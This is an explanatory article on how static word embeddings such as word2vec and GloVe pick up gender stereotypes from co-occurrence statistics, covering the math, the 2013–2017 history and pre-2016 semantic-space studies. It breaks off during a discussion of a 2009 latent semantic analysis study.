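# Social stereotypes in word embeddings, and why they went unmeasured until 2016

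## Word vectors and the years from 2013 to 2017

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text, using only which words tend to appear near each other. The technique is useful because software can compare, add and sort numbers, but can do little with the letters of a word like "nurse".

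Two systems made embeddings popular: word2vec, published by researchers at Google in 2013, and GloVe, published by researchers at Stanford University in 2014. Both groups made their results freely available. They wanted to capture meaning and grammar, but the vectors also captured social stereotypes from the training text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, from an analogy that Google's vectors had produced. By their estimate, other researchers had by then written hundreds or thousands of papers about embeddings and their applications, from web search to parsing résumés.

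### Comparing two words

A word vector is the list of numbers that represents a word, and 300 numbers is a common length. No person assigns the numbers, and a single number seldom has a meaning that a reader could name. Word2vec and GloVe are both static embeddings, which means they give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. The word "bank" therefore has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan.

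A vector can also be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. Two words count as alike when their arrows point in nearly the same direction, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The upper part is the dot product, which is the sum obtained by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other. The lower part is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the result. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. Many researchers first scale every vector to length one, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

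The release page for Google's *word2vec* gives a real case. The nearest word to "france" is "spain", with a cosine of 0.679, followed by "belgium" at 0.666 and "netherlands" at 0.652; "catalonia" comes tenth at 0.534. (The page heads this column "cosine distance", although the larger numbers belong to the closer words.)

### King minus man plus woman

Similarity was an old idea in 2013. What caught people's attention was that the differences between vectors also seemed to mean something. A toy embedding with three numbers per word, invented for the purpose, shows how:

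| Word | Male | Female | Royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| king | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Vector arithmetic can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves (0, 0, 1), which represents royalty without a sex. Adding "woman" gives (0, 1, 1), the vector for "queen".

In a real embedding the columns have no labels and the sum never lands exactly on a word. The program therefore computes king − man + woman and searches the whole vocabulary for the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the result. It skips the words in the question, as Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) mention in passing in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, so "king", "man" and "woman" can never be the answer, however close they lie. This rule later became central to a dispute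 about what such analogies prove.

This exercise, called the analogy task, was the standard test for word vectors. The first word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), counted an answer as correct only when the nearest word matched the expected one exactly. One of its largest models got 65.6% of the questions right, against 24.6% for the best of the older vectors tested. The paper also lists sample answers from a smaller model. Given Japan and sushi, the model paired Germany with bratwurst. Given Berlusconi and Silvio, it correctly paired Obama with Barack but wrongly paired Putin with Medvedev.

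Nobody had given the program a definition of a capital city or a first name. Google emphasized this when it announced the software, and it is why the results impressed people. It also means that nobody had chosen which relationships the vectors would capture.

### Who released what

Tomas Mikolov and three colleagues at Google submitted the first word2vec paper on 16 January 2013 and revised it that September. CIIRC (2023), the Czech institute where Mikolov later led a research team, quotes him as saying that the ICLR conference, then in its first year, rejected the paper. He credits part of its eventual success to the free code, which let other people reproduce the results.

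The code project dates from 30 July 2013, and Google's *Learning the meaning behind words* (2013) announced it to the public on 14 August. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the program. In October, Mikolov and his co-authors reported that the program could process more than 100 billion words in a day on a single machine.

Most people who worked with word2vec never ran it on their own text, because Google also published vectors it had already trained. The best-known set was trained on about 100 billion words of Google News and holds 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Phrases such as "san francisco" have their own entries, which is why "computer programmer" could appear as a single answer. This set is separate from the vectors in the January paper, whose largest models used 6 billion words, and it was released later. In December 2013, *Learning Representations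 of Text using Neural Networks* (Mikolov, 2013), a set of slides for a workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference, still listed the model for common words and phrases as coming "soon". The training took about nine hours, according to a release note by Mikolov that the text-analysis project Cultural Cartography reproduces.

GloVe, short for "global vectors", came from Stanford the following year. The programmers released version 1.0 in August 2014, and Pennington, Socher and Manning presented the method in *GloVe* (2014) at a language-processing conference in Doha that October. Word2vec learns by predicting neighbouring words, while GloVe starts from a table that counts how often each word occurs near each other word. Both produce a file of vectors, so the user sees little difference.

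The Stanford NLP Group offered several such files, built from Wikipedia and newswire text, from Twitter, or from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The largest Common Crawl set draws on 840 billion tokens (running words and punctuation marks) and has a vocabulary of 2.2 million words, with 300 numbers each. Stanford put the files under a public-domain licence and still maintains the collection, most recently adding vectors in July 2025.

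The 2016 analogy study mainly used the Google News vectors, and the psychological study that followed it mainly used GloVe vectors trained on web text. Both research groups could download what they needed and start measuring.

### Bias, stereotype and the gender direction

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a vector that points from male words towards female words, which is the gender direction in its simplest form. If the analogy arithmetic works, such a direction has to exist. The Stanford group explains on its GloVe page that man − woman, king − queen and brother − sister should be roughly equal, because the same thing, "sex or gender", separates the words in each pair. Mikolov's 2013 slides include a two-dimensional plot of she and he, queen and king, actress and actor, landlady and landlord, and hen and cock that shows this direction.

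The pronouns are a practical choice. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, got similar but noisier results from "man" and "woman", which each have more than one meaning.

With the arrow in hand, any word can have a score. The dot product of a word w with the gender direction splits into two parts:

w · (she − he) = w · she − w · he

For vectors of length one, the right-hand side is the word's cosine similarity to "she" minus its cosine similarity to "he". Suppose "nurse" has a similarity of 0.40 to "she" and 0.25 to "he" (these figures are invented). Its score is 0.15, on the female side. A word equally close to both would score zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues divide the score by the length of the arrow, which changes the scale. In their June paper, they subtract "she" from "he", which flips the sign.

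In this literature, a word is biased if it lies measurably closer to words for one social group than to words for another. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" is not suspicious in itself, since nurses and women are all human beings and "nurse" is fairly close to "man" as well. Some words should also be closer to one group. "Brother" belongs nearer to "man" by definition, and an embedding that put it midway between "man" and "woman" would be a worse embedding. The interesting cases are words such as "nurse" or "programmer", whose definitions leave gender open.

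A stereotype is narrower than a bias. It is an association that many people make between a social group and a trait or role, so a score computed from word vectors cannot establish one by itself. Researchers also have to find out what people think, either by asking them or by using existing findings from psychology.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, use "bias" both for problematic associations about race or gender and for associations they consider morally neutral, such as those concerning flowers and insects. They also use it for associations that match the facts, such as those reflecting the share of women in an occupation. The term therefore does not settle whether an association does harm. In ordinary English a bias is a fault, and a good deal of confusion about these studies comes from reading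 the technical term in its ordinary sense.

### The Implicit Association Test

The flowers and insects come from a 1998 experiment on people by the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues. It introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers associations from how quickly a person sorts words.

In the test, words appear on a screen one at a time. In one block, the participant presses the left key for the name of a flower or a pleasant word, and the right key for the name of an insect or an unpleasant word. "Tulip" and "love" go left, while "wasp" and "filth" go right. In a later block, insects share the left key with pleasant words, and flowers share the right key with unpleasant ones. Most people sort more slowly in this block, even though the words and keys are the same. Researchers treat the difference in average reaction time as a sign that the person associates flowers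 with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones.

The same procedure can test for a gender stereotype when male and female terms replace flowers and insects, and career and family words replace pleasant and unpleasant ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite earlier IAT research in which participants associated female terms with family and the liberal arts, and male terms with careers and science. Participants often do not report these associations when asked, and may not know they have them.

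Caliskan and her co-authors applied established psychological tests to word vectors by measuring cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

### From the first paper to *Science*

The historian Ben Schmidt was the first person known to have published a gender direction from word2vec as a way to study stereotyped language. In his blog post *Rejecting the gender binary*, dated 29 October 2015, Schmidt subtracted "he" from "she" in vectors built from about 14 million reviews of university teachers.

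Computer scientists took up the subject the next summer. Bolukbasi's group, at Boston University and Microsoft Research, wrote in a June 2016 workshop paper that they were initiating the study of stereotypes in word embeddings. In their longer July paper, but not in the June one, they acknowledged that Schmidt had identified the bias independently. Caliskan and colleagues posted their preprint in August, and *Science* published the journal version (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) the following April.

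| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2013 | Mikolov and colleagues submit the first word2vec paper |
| 14 August 2013 | Google announces the free word2vec code |
| August to October 2014 | Stanford releases GloVe; Pennington and colleagues present the paper |
| 29 or 30 October 2015 | Schmidt posts the analysis of teacher reviews |
| June 2016 | Bolukbasi and colleagues present the workshop paper |
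| July 2016 | Bolukbasi and colleagues post the longer paper |
| 25 August 2016 | Caliskan and colleagues post the preprint |
| 14 April 2017 | *Science* publishes Caliskan and colleagues |

The length of the delay depends on which dates are compared. The June 2016 workshop paper appeared three years and five months after the first word2vec paper, and the *Science* paper appeared four years and three months after it. The workshop paper came at most two and a half years after the release of the Google News vectors, which the public could not yet download in December 2013, and about two years after GloVe. Counting to Schmidt's post instead shortens the first figure to two years and nine months, though it was a blog post addressed mainly to scholars in the humanities.

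These gaps are not long by the standards of science in general, but they are long for a measurement this easy. The files were free, everybody was already using the same arithmetic on capitals and currencies, and the gender pairs were on Mikolov's slides in the first year. Psychologists had been measuring the corresponding associations in people since 1998. So the first question is why researchers who constantly examined their vectors took until 2016 to test them for social stereotypes.

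Schmidt had already tried removing the gender direction from the vectors, and Bolukbasi's July paper offered a more careful procedure. The group wrote that applications could use the resulting embeddings "without amplifying gender bias". Other researchers soon began to test that claim.

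## How training on neighbouring words produces stereotypes

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words occur near each other, so any stereotype in their vectors comes from the words that appear together in the training text. A single training step is enough to show how this happens.

### One step of skip-gram

Google's word2vec program offers two training methods. Skip-gram predicts the words around a given word, while the continuous bag-of-words method (CBOW) predicts a word from the words around it. The public Google News vectors come from CBOW, according to Pennington and colleagues. The theory below concerns skip-gram, but both methods learn from the same windows of text.

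Take an invented sentence: "The nurse said she left the hospital late." With a window of five words on each side, the neighbours of "nurse" are "the", "said", "she", "left", "the" again and "hospital". Each neighbour forms one training pair with "nurse". The program keeps two vectors for every word in its vocabulary: a word vector for when the word is at the centre of the window, and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. For the pair nurse–hospital, the program does the following:

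1. It computes the dot product of the word vector for "nurse" and the context vector for "hospital".
2. It converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This number is the current estimate of the probability that the pair came from real text.
3. It draws a few words at random from the vocabulary, say "carburettor" and "Thursday", and makes the same estimate for each of them paired with "nurse".
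4. It shifts the vectors slightly, so that the estimate for "hospital" rises and the estimates for the random words fall.

The random words are called negative samples, and the method's full name is skip-gram with negative sampling. For a word vector w, the context vector c of a true neighbour and the context vectors n₁ to nₖ of k random words, training maximises

log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

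and one step changes the word vector by

Δw = η [(1 − σ(w · c)) c − σ(w · n₁) n₁ − … − σ(w · nₖ) nₖ]

where η is a small number that sets the step size. Early in training the dot products are close to zero, so σ is about 0.5. The vector for "nurse" then moves half a step towards "hospital" and half a step away from "carburettor". The context vectors move by the same rule. The program then takes the pair nurse–she and does exactly the same thing with it.

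Mikolov and colleagues introduced negative sampling to save time, because the original formula compared each neighbour with the whole vocabulary of 100,000 to 10 million terms at every step. They found that comparing it with 5 to 20 random words is enough for a small body of text, and 2 to 5 for a large one. The program draws each random word in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often.

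It also throws away many occurrences of very common words before training. The chance of discarding an occurrence is 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. By this formula, a pronoun that makes up one word in a thousand loses 90% of its occurrences. Mikolov and his co-authors reasoned that occurrences of "France" near "Paris" improve its vector more than occurrences near "the", since nearly every word occurs near "the". Both adjustments depend only on a word's frequency, not its meaning.

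### GloVe's table of counts

GloVe first goes through the text and fills a large table X, in which the cell Xᵢⱼ records how often word j occurs near word i. Pennington and colleagues used a window of ten words on each side and gave closer neighbours more weight: a neighbour d words away adds 1/d to the count. In the sentence about the nurse, "she" adds 1/2 to its cell and "hospital" adds 1/5.

The program then looks for vectors that reproduce the logarithms of these counts. It minimises

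J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the word vector of word i, and w̃ⱼ is the context vector of word j. The numbers bᵢ and b̃ⱼ are adjustments, one for each word, that absorb the effect of some words being common and others rare. (Programmers call them "biases", which has nothing to do with stereotypes.) The expression in the second bracket is the error for one cell, and the function f sets how much that error counts:

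f(x) = (x/100)^(3/4) for x below 100, and 1 otherwise

A cell with a count of 10 gets a weight of about 0.18, and a cell with a count of zero gets none. Zeros make up 75% to 95% of the table, so the program skips most of it.

Pennington and his co-authors arrived at this formula from an observation about ratios. In a text of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is only 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, it is 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. The ratio picks out what distinguishes ice from steam, so they designed the method to make differences between vectors match the logarithms of such ratios:

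(w_ice − w_steam) · w̃_solid ≈ log [P(solid | ice) / P(solid | steam)]

The same formula applies to any two words. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives the gender direction. The dot product of this direction with the context vector for "nurse" is roughly the logarithm of how many times more likely "nurse" is to occur near "she" than near "he". If "nurse" is twice as likely near "she", the result is about log 2, or 0.69. The method therefore captures differences between the words that occur near "she" and "he", including stereotyped differences, just as it does for "ice" and "steam".

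### Pointwise mutual information

Skip-gram looks quite different from GloVe, since it never builds a table. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that it works towards one anyway. The entries of this implicit table are values of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists had long used to find words that go together:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

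The numerator is how often the two words occur together, and the denominator is how often they would do so by chance, given how common each one is. PMI is positive when the words occur together more often than they would by chance, negative when they do so less often, and zero when the two rates are equal.

The proof follows from counting how often the program meets a given pair. It meets the pair as a true pair as many times as the pair occurs in the text. It also meets it as a false pair, on average k times the number expected by chance, because it draws k random words for every true neighbour. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is therefore true/(true + false). The estimate is σ(w · c), and solving for the dot product gives

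w · c = log (true/false) = PMI(w, c) − log k

Some invented counts show what this means for "nurse". Suppose a text yields a million pairs, of which 1,000 have "nurse" at the centre.

| Neighbour | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs counted | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | 2 | 20 | 2.30 |
| she | 10 | 20 | 0.69 |
| he | 20 | 10 | −0.69 |

With k = 5, nurse–hospital appears 20 times as a true pair and about 10 times as a false one. The best dot product is therefore log 2, or 0.69, which equals 2.30 − log 5.

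Most readers would call the first row knowledge about nursing. The other two rows, for the pronouns, reflect who nurses are, or who writers assume they are. Neither objective distinguishes between these kinds of association, because each applies the same formula to every cell in the table. To leave out the pronoun rows, someone would have to specify which words concern gender and which associations to ignore, and neither word2vec nor GloVe accepts such an instruction.

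Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) put it more bluntly in the first draft of the psychological study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. Using "bias" in its broad technical sense, they write that "bias is the regularities discovered".

Levy and Goldberg's result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every cell independently. Vectors of a few hundred numbers are too short for that, so the program finds an approximation that fits frequent pairs better than rare ones. In a test on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with k = 5, skip-gram fell 39% short of the best possible value of its objective with 100 numbers per word, and 7% short with 1,000.

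GloVe is trained to fit the logarithm of each co-occurrence count. Once its per-word adjustments have absorbed the words' frequencies, this becomes PMI, up to a constant. A 2024 comparison, *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, therefore groups skip-gram and GloVe together as methods related to the PMI table. Pennington and colleagues had already argued that counting and predicting methods are not fundamentally very different, since both draw on the same co-occurrence statistics.

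### Second-order association

The dot products above pair a word vector with a context vector. Users of skip-gram usually discard the context vectors, and a comparison of "nurse" with "she" is normally between two word vectors. Two word vectors are similar when the words have similar neighbours, even if the words never occur near each other. This similarity of neighbours is called a second-order association, as distinct from direct co-occurrence, which is a first-order association.

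A small table shows the difference. The counts are invented, and there are only three contexts:

| Word | dress | ward | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| he | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| nurse | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The table contains no count of "nurse" with either pronoun. If each row serves as a vector, the cosine similarities are

cos(nurse, she) = (1×6 + 8×3 + 0×1) / (√65 × √46) = 30 / 54.7 = 0.55

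cos(nurse, he) = (1×1 + 8×2 + 0×6) / (√65 × √41) = 17 / 51.6 = 0.33

So "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", although no sentence contains both "nurse" and "she". This is partly because "she" occurs slightly more often than "he" near "ward". But the larger effect comes from "engine", which occurs six times near "he" and never near "nurse". Those six counts add nothing to the top of the fraction for "he" but make the bottom much larger, which puts "he" further from "nurse".

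Raw counts keep the arithmetic simple, but both systems work with logarithms. After adding one to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, converting the table to PMI gives a cosine of 0.10 with "she" and −0.55 with "he". The order is the same as with raw counts, but the gap is wider.

GloVe mixes both orders of association. Its programmers found that adding each word's two vectors together gave slightly better results, and so they used the sum. Multiplying out the dot product of two such sums gives four terms:

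(wᵢ + w̃ᵢ) · (wⱼ + w̃ⱼ) = wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + w̃ᵢ · wⱼ + wᵢ · wⱼ + w̃ᵢ · w̃ⱼ

The first two terms reflect how often the words occur together, and the last two reflect how similar their neighbours are.

Levy and Goldberg remarked that they knew of no formal proof that skip-gram brings words with similar contexts together, although it plainly seemed to. In *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019) tested the stronger claim that two words become similar even when they share no neighbours, if their neighbours have neighbours in common. In their example, from a collection of British texts, "Party" often follows "Communist" and "Government" often follows "British", so "Party" and "Government" share few neighbours. But "Communist" and "British" are similar because both precede words such as "authorities".

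(Their terms are shifted by one step from those used here. They call shared neighbours "first-order" overlap, and shared neighbours of neighbours "second-order" overlap.)

To isolate the effect, they generated artificial pairs of words. One group of ten target words shared their neighbours. A second group had entirely different neighbours, but those neighbours had neighbours in common. In a third group nothing overlapped at either level. The figures are average cosine distances, which are 1 minus the cosine, so that 0 means the vectors point the same way:

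| Overlap between the words | Skip-gram | Table of positive PMI values |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neighbours | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Only neighbours of neighbours | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| None | 0.79 | 1.00 |

A plain PMI table with its negative values set to zero treats words such as "Party" and "Government" as unrelated, while skip-gram treats them as identical. This is because "Communist" and "British" occur near the same words, so skip-gram gives them similar context vectors, which pull "Party" and "Government" in the same direction.

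Real text is messier, and when Schlechtweg and colleagues added neighbours of neighbours to the training pairs from a small web collection, the results only partly matched their predictions. The artificial test still matters for stereotypes because it implies that "nurse" can move towards "she" through chains of words that include neither.

The gender direction itself is just as hard to trace to particular sentences. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) took a table of word co-occurrences from Wikipedia and, for each type of analogy, zeroed the counts for the word pairs that illustrate it. For gender, this removed every count of "man" near "woman" or "king" near "queen". The accuracy of the analogies barely fell.

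They explain this with a simplified model of language. In this model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or royal, and each attribute independently multiplies the chance that the word will occur near any other word. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Two words that differ in only one attribute therefore differ by the same vector, whatever their other attributes are, which is why king − man + woman gives "queen".

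The model also shows why deleting the pairs achieves so little. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table. The pairs that differ only in sex fill 256 cells, or 0.4%. The other 99.6% still carry the difference between male and female words, because it affects how those words combine with the rest of the vocabulary.

Korchinski and colleagues call the model a great simplification, since it ignores words with several meanings and attributes that depend on one another. It also doesn't address stereotypes as such. But if "nurse" occurs near the words that tend to appear around female words, its vector will shift in the same direction as theirs, even though "nurse" isn't female by definition.

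### What people leave unsaid

Second-order association also helps explain why embeddings learn stereotypes that phrase counts would reverse. In ordinary English text, "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that anyone who counted these phrases would conclude that nurses are more often male than quarterbacks are.

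The cause is reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. References to somebody's eyes are about 390 times as common as references to somebody's spleen, although nearly everyone has both. Motorcycles in the United States crash about 650 times as often per mile travelled as planes, yet the text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

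Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people don't mention things in proportion to how common they are. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. People mention that a man has one leg but seldom that he has two, because the listener already assumes it. The second is that people prefer interesting subjects. The first reason also explains the phrase "male nurse", since writers add "male" because readers would otherwise picture a woman. The phrase is common because of the stereotype, but anyone who simply counted how often it appears would take it as evidence against the stereotype.

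Sheep are the standard example, since nobody could learn their usual colour from counts of English phrases. "Black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French, but in Korean "white sheep" is ahead by 1.5 to 1.

Yet the Google News vectors place "nurse" nearer to "female" than to "male". The toy table helps to explain why. Suppose it had a fourth context, "male", with counts of 0 for "she", 1 for "he" and 3 for "nurse". The cosine of "nurse" with "she" would fall from 0.55 to 0.51, and its cosine with "he" would rise from 0.33 to 0.36. The phrase "male nurse" has some effect, but it fills only one cell in the row for "nurse", and the rest of that row still resembles the row for "she". With a real vocabulary, that cell would be one of hundreds of thousands in the row.

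Many of those columns are also unaffected by the bias towards the unusual. Gordon and Van Durme note that people rarely state what everybody expects, but often presuppose it. Someone is unlikely to say that people have two legs, but may well say "both my legs hurt". Similarly, few writers state that a nurse is a woman, but many write that the nurse took off her coat. The training program counts that "her" like any other neighbouring word.

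Adam Kalai, one of Bolukbasi's co-authors, found that in the public Google News vectors, "sheep" is closer to "white" than to "black", despite the 25-to-1 ratio. Kalai took this as a sign that embeddings do more than rescale word counts, but did not suggest that they are always accurate in such cases.

A single word is weak evidence, and there may be a simpler explanation. Google's researchers merged frequent word pairs, such as "san francisco", into single entries before training. If "black sheep" was one of them, its occurrences did not count towards "sheep". Bolukbasi and colleagues claim only that embeddings may get around reporting bias "in some cases".

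Second-order similarity is not always the better measure. Raw counts of phrases such as "male nurse" are misleading, but direct co-occurrence still holds a good deal of information. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) uses trained embeddings to estimate how strongly each word co-occurs with words that define a gender. These estimates are smoother than raw counts because the embedding uses similar words to fill gaps in the counts. Across three kinds of word representation and two collections of text, they consistently measured bias more accurately than cosine similarity did, and they indicated a more severe bias towards female.

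### Tracing an association to particular articles

A stereotype can build up from millions of small adjustments, which makes it hard to trace to particular texts. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) found a way to do this for GloVe. They used 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and about 29,000 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia.

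Their main measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), Caliskan and colleagues' adaptation of the IAT. In this version, a positive score means science words lie closer to male words, and arts words closer to female words. The highest possible score is 2. The *Times* vectors scored 1.14 and the Wikipedia vectors 0.96.

A document's contribution is the score with the document minus the score without it. Measuring this directly would mean deleting each document in turn and training again, which is infeasible for 1.4 million documents. GloVe also starts from random numbers, so the score varies between training runs by more than a typical document could change it.

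Brunet and colleagues estimated the contribution instead, with a technique from statistics called an influence function. GloVe's table is a sum of smaller tables, one for each document, so removing an article means subtracting its counts. The influence function then estimates how far the best-fitting vectors would move in response, from the slope and curvature of GloVe's objective at the point where training ended:

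new wᵢ ≈ old wᵢ − (1/V) Hᵢ⁻¹ [slope with the article removed − slope with the article present]

V is the size of the vocabulary, and Hᵢ describes the curvature for word i. The researchers made the calculation feasible by treating the context vectors and the per-word adjustments as fixed, which let them solve for each word separately. They had to do this only for those of the test's 32 words that occurred in the article.

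They then checked the estimates by deleting sets of articles and training new embeddings on what remained. The predicted and actual scores agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985 in every configuration), although the method underestimated the change when the score reversed sign. Deleting sets chosen for their influence changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for randomly chosen sets.

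Removing the ten Wikipedia articles that contributed most to the association cut the score by 40%, while removing the ten chosen by a simpler method based on PMI cut it by 4%. Removing 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07% of the total, reversed the association, so that science words were closer to female words.

When the researchers removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to GloVe's score, the word2vec score also fell, from 1.35 to 0.11. Those articles make up less than 1% of the collection, and the vectors solved analogies about as well without them. This supports the view that the two systems pick up the same patterns. The researchers found further support when they ran 2,000 association tests with random word lists on both the GloVe vectors and a plain table of positive PMI values from the same text. The table's scores accounted for about 73% of the variation in GloVe's. Much of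 the association is therefore present in the counts before training, but this doesn't show whether training strengthens it.

The titles of the most influential articles mostly fit their effect on the association between science and men. An obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand contributed the most to the association, and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list made up almost entirely of men, was also near the top. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced the association more than any other article but one. A guide to events on Long Island was an exception, because it strengthened the association despite mentioning an astronomy evening hosted by a women's science group.

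Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms of them alongside male or female words. These articles are examples of second-order association in real newspaper text. An editor searching for articles that mention both "she" and "physics" would have missed them.

The score is the balance of all the articles, most of which have a very small effect. The 0.07% figure doesn't show that a few bad articles cause the stereotype, because the researchers deliberately picked articles that push the score in one direction and left in place those that push it the other way.

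The test is also partly responsible. Many of the influential articles concerned astronomy or contained the word "hers", and Brunet and colleagues found that "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their respective lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few sentences, so a handful of articles can change it substantially, yet the test weights it the same as a common word such as "he". The researchers warn that anyone who controls a few well-chosen documents could therefore manipulate the score without changing much else in the embedding.

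## Measurements made before 2016

Psychologists and cognitive scientists were computing word vectors years before word2vec, and a few searched the vectors for stereotypes. Others looked for stereotypes in plain word counts. Most of these researchers wanted to learn about people rather than software, including what people believe and whether the Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures those beliefs. In 2015 Schmidt used word2vec to look for stereotypes.

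### Semantic spaces

The older name for a set of word vectors is a semantic space. In the simplest kind, a program counts how often each word occurs near each of a fixed list of context words. Those counts, adjusted for how common the words are, form the word's vector. Bilovich and Bryson (2008), in *Detecting the Evolution of Semantics and Individual Beliefs Through Statistical Analysis*, suggested that such a space could reveal the biases of whoever wrote the text. Unlike the IAT, which needs living participants, this method can be used on text by people who have died.

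A 2008 paper proposed that if positive words lie closer to male words than to female words, the text's author probably views men more favourably. The association test of 2016 has much the same design, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, co-wrote both papers. In 2008 Bryson was also interested in text as a possible source of the things people know but never state, which a machine with human-like understanding would have to pick up.

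Bilovich and Bryson first checked their method against a known effect. People recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and the psychologists Ratcliff and McKoon had measured the difference in 1992. Bilovich and Bryson built vectors for the same words from the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of modern English, with a window of ten words on each side.

| Word shown just before | Average reaction time (milliseconds) | Average cosine similarity |
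|---|---|---|
| One that people name in free association | 500 | 0.657 |
| One that often occurs with it in text | 528 | 0.571 |
| One that occurs with it less often | 532 | 0.527 |
| Unrelated | 549 | 0.426 |

The two columns put the four kinds of word in the same order, so the space did reflect something about how people process words. Bilovich and Bryson also tried to reproduce IAT results, comparing the corpus with a Catholic translation of the Bible and 35 of Shakespeare's plays. They used words such as "good", "bad", "black", "white", "man" and "woman", and hoped to find, for instance, that "good" was closer to "right" than to "left". They report that they could not reproduce the results, at least in the two texts with many authors.

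In Shakespeare, "women" lay near words for good things and "woman" near words for trouble. Between the Bible and modern English, "dog" moved closer to people and to moral words. These findings are suggestive but weak, because they were read from two-dimensional drawings, which distort the distances between words.

Using single words may have been part of the trouble, since "left" is also the past tense of "leave". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues explain that comparing just two words is noisy because many words have several meanings. Bryson returned to the problem in 2016, this time comparing lists of words.

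Three social psychologists at British universities were already using word lists in 2009. In *A Latent Semantic Analysis of Gender Stereotype-Consistency and Narrowness in American English*, Lenton, Sedikides and Bruder asked whether gender stereotypes are part of what English words mean. They worried that people around the world who were learning American English might be learning its stereotypes too.

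Latent semantic analysis, a method from the 1990s, starts with a table of which words occur in which passages and compresses it with singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that best reproduce the table. Lenton and her co-authors kept 300 of these patterns, so each word had a vector of 300 numbers, and they compared the vectors by cosine similarity. These vectors have the same form as word2vec vectors. The text was nearly 11 million words of the textbooks, novels and newspapers that American students read between third grade and the first year of college.

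They tested 118 words, 47 for roles such as "engineer" and "nurse" and 71 for traits such as "bold" and "gentle". The lists came from a standard questionnaire about masculinity and femininity, a survey of which roles men and women would like to have, and ratings by 143 people online. The researchers dropped some roles for which the survey contradicted tradition. For example, women showed more interest than men in being chemists and biologists, so neither role went on the feminine list. The lists therefore reflect stereotypes and not just preferences, and they were compiled independently of the text.

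For each word, the researchers averaged its similarity to "man", "he" and "him", and did the same for "woman", "she" and "her":

| Words | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine roles | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Neutral roles | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Feminine roles | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Masculine traits | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Neutral traits | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Feminine traits | 0.21 | 0.20 |

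Randomly paired words usually score between −0.01 and 0.03, so these small scores are not negligible. The stereotype is clear for roles and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Even the neutral roles, including "doctor", "lawyer" and "editor", lean towards men.

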